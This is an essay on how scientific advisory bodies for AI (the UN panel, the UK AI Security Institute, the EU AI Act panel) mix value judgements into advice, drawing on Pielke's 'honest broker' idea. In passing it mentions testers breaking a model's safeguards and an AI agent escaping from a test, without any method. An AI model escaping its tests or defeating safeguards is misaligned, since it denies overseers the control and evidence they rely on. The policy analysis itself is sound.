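The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a panel of 40 experts who serve three-year terms and write "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The Inquirer reports that an American representative complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen them.

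Governments disagreed about how much control they should have over the UN's scientific panel on AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted a limited role in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested letting an advisory council change the wording of reports by a two-thirds vote. Governments ended up with no power to approve the panel's findings, whereas at the IPCC they approve the summaries for policymakers. That makes the panel faster and harder to censor, but governments may find it easier to ignore a report they had no part in approving. Companies could also influence the panel, since four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology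 firms.

In its first report, published in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) writes that a "balanced approach" to governing AI would combine binding laws with voluntary measures. It calls a UN-based platform for discussion "one promising option". Both statements are close to recommendations. Someone who thinks voluntary promises are worthless, or who opposes any binding law, would not call a mixture balanced. The panel can reasonably say that it was describing options, but it did not make the case for the other options in the same way.

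At the launch of the panel's scientific report, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Giving political advice is part of his job, but listeners could easily have taken it for one of the panel's findings.

Governments should not treat the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report as independent confirmation of each other. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, and two other panel members are senior advisers to the report. The panel also cites the report when it explains why policymakers may have to act before the evidence is clear. Both groups may well be right, but with this much overlap they could share the same mistakes.

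#### The UK AI Security Institute

The institute is a research organisation within the British government. It "is not a regulator itself and will not determine government regulation", according to a description published by the UK Parliament. But the minister for AI told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) that the institute had tested over 30 models by April 2026 and suggested ways to reduce their risks, which led companies to change models before release.

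Each suggestion involves a judgement about values as well as a test result. If testers get past a model's safeguards after ten hours of work, they have to decide whether safeguards that last ten hours are good enough before they suggest an improvement. The company can refuse, so the institute isn't forcing its values on anyone, but the public usually can't see what the institute suggested or why.

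Ministers, not scientists, decided which harms the UK's AI Safety Institute should study. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Elected politicians are the right people to set such priorities, provided nobody later treats the institute's lack of findings on bias as evidence that bias is harmless.

#### The EU's scientific panel

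The EU panel is the hardest case, because its findings can start a legal process. Under the AI Act, it may send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for being classified as a systemic risk. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer and test the model. If the Commission classifies the model as a systemic risk, the developer must assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

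The problem of inductive risk arises again when the panel decides whether to issue an alert. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a small model is as capable as those above the compute threshold. One member might consider this enough, since an alert only starts an inquiry. Another might want a 50 per cent chance, because an inquiry costs the developer money and could frighten off its customers.

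The Commission makes the final decision and can act without an alert, so the panel can neither classify a model nor prevent its classification. This resembles the IAEA, where inspectors report to governments, which then decide what to do. But the Commission is unelected, although the European Parliament can force it to resign. It also chooses the panel's members, so a Commission that wanted to avoid a confrontation with a developer could appoint experts who were reluctant to raise an alarm and then point out that they hadn't raised one.

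The legislature could make this less likely by stating how strong a suspicion justifies an alert. The panel could publish the number of votes for and against each alert, including alerts it decided not to send, and the Commission could be required to reply within, say, 30 days. Some details would have to stay secret, but the votes and the standard could be public.

### Whether the testers should become the regulator

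In September 2024 the British government was planning to make the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, more independent. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) supported putting it on a legal footing with limited political control, but argued that it should not become a regulator, because regulating would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. The think tank compared it to the National Physical Laboratory, a measurement institute with no regulatory powers. Developers may be more willing to show their models to testers who cannot fine them.

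The paper also recommended that Parliament leave technical details, including thresholds, to "competent and sufficiently resourced authorities". This is boundary work in Gieryn's sense, because calling a threshold a technical detail takes the value choices in it away from Parliament.

The campaign group ControlAI takes the opposite view. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn the institute into a regulator that licenses developers who train models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It would also license data centres that can perform more than 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. About 100 H100 chips could reach that speed, but they would take more than three years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so this second licence would apply to many sites that could hardly train a frontier model alone.

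ControlAI's proposal separates some advice from decisions. A board would set thresholds and could order companies to shut models down, while a separate group of scientists would advise it. But ControlAI does not specify who would appoint the board, which matters more for democratic control than whether the scientists sit in a separate group.

In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stressed that the institute is not a regulator. They also listed what voluntary cooperation does not guarantee, including access to new models before release and action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) likewise warn in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot compel companies to share models and that its access has been under threat.

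These weaknesses count against the Tony Blair Institute's argument. If the testers depend on developers' goodwill, they have a reason to avoid findings that might lead developers to withdraw access. The public should not trust testers who are dependent in this way, though that dependence may be why developers trust them.

But the testers could get a legal right of access without becoming the regulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and can compel witnesses to provide evidence, but it cannot make rules for airlines. It sends recommendations to the transport authorities, and the government must answer within 90 days. The board can also criticise the aviation regulator, which would be much harder if the two were the same body. Similarly, an institute that had licensed a model would have a reason to play down later evidence that the model was dangerous.

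Separation also has drawbacks. Two bodies would compete for the same few experts, and the regulator might wait for test results while a dangerous model was already in use. The regulator would therefore need the power to suspend a model before receiving a full report. Still, Parliament could give the institute access and a separate regulator the power to stop releases, as long as elected representatives set the limits that the regulator enforced.

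### Keeping values out or stating them openly

One remedy for hidden value judgements is to keep values out of scientific advice. Another is for advisers to state the values and show what would follow from different ones. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. defines an honest broker as an adviser who sets out a range of policy options and leaves the choice to others. He contrasts honest brokers with advocates, who argue for one option, and with "stealth advocates", who do so while claiming to report only the science.

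Pielke thinks people do not always need an honest broker. If a tornado is approaching, everyone in the building wants to survive, so they mainly need to know where it is heading. In a dispute about abortion, more scientific information will not bring people together, because they disagree about values. Whether an AI agent has escaped from a test is a question like the tornado's path. How much risk to accept from a useful model is closer to the abortion dispute, although facts still matter.

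Suppose a health service wants to use AI to process a million prescriptions a year. All the figures are invented.

| Option | Dangerous mistakes a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | 300 | £20 million |
| AI works alone | 500 | £2 million |
| AI works and pharmacists check everything | 50 | £22 million |

An adviser who says that the AI is "not reliable enough" has rejected the second option without saying why. An adviser who keeps values out would report only that it makes a mistake in 1 of every 2,000 prescriptions. An honest broker would publish the whole table and let the health minister decide whether preventing 450 mistakes is worth £20 million.

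Keeping values out of scientific advice helps international bodies because governments that disagree about regulation can still nominate experts to the same panel if it promises not to recommend a policy. But a strict ban on values is impossible to obey, because advisers must choose topics, methods and words. If they pretend to obey it, their values end up in words such as "required" and "balanced", where legislators have trouble finding them. Advisers may also leave out the comparison that legislators most need because they are trying too hard to avoid value judgments.

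Setting out alternatives takes more time and requires experts in economics and law as well as AI. It also gives power to whoever draws up the list. The table, for example, leaves out the option of using AI alone and spending the £18 million saved on nurses, which might prevent more deaths than checking prescriptions would. Advisers could reduce this problem by letting the legislature, including opposition parties, add options before work begins.

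Offering policy options without recommending one does not guarantee political support, because few politicians have a strong reason to defend advisers who never endorse their positions. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, although the office had carefully avoided taking sides and cost only about $20 million a year.

On balance, stating the values openly is the better remedy when a finding is likely to affect a decision about a particular model. The delay is worth it if legislators would otherwise unknowingly adopt somebody else's risk tolerance. For plain measurements, such as how often a safeguard fails, advisers can usually publish the figure and its uncertainty without a list of options.

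The two international bodies could describe several policies without new mandates, because this is different from recommending one. In a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, Bengio and the sociologist Alondra Nelson noted that no "policy-options" layer exists between scientific evidence and legislation, and proposed that scientists outline possible courses of action without dictating the choice.
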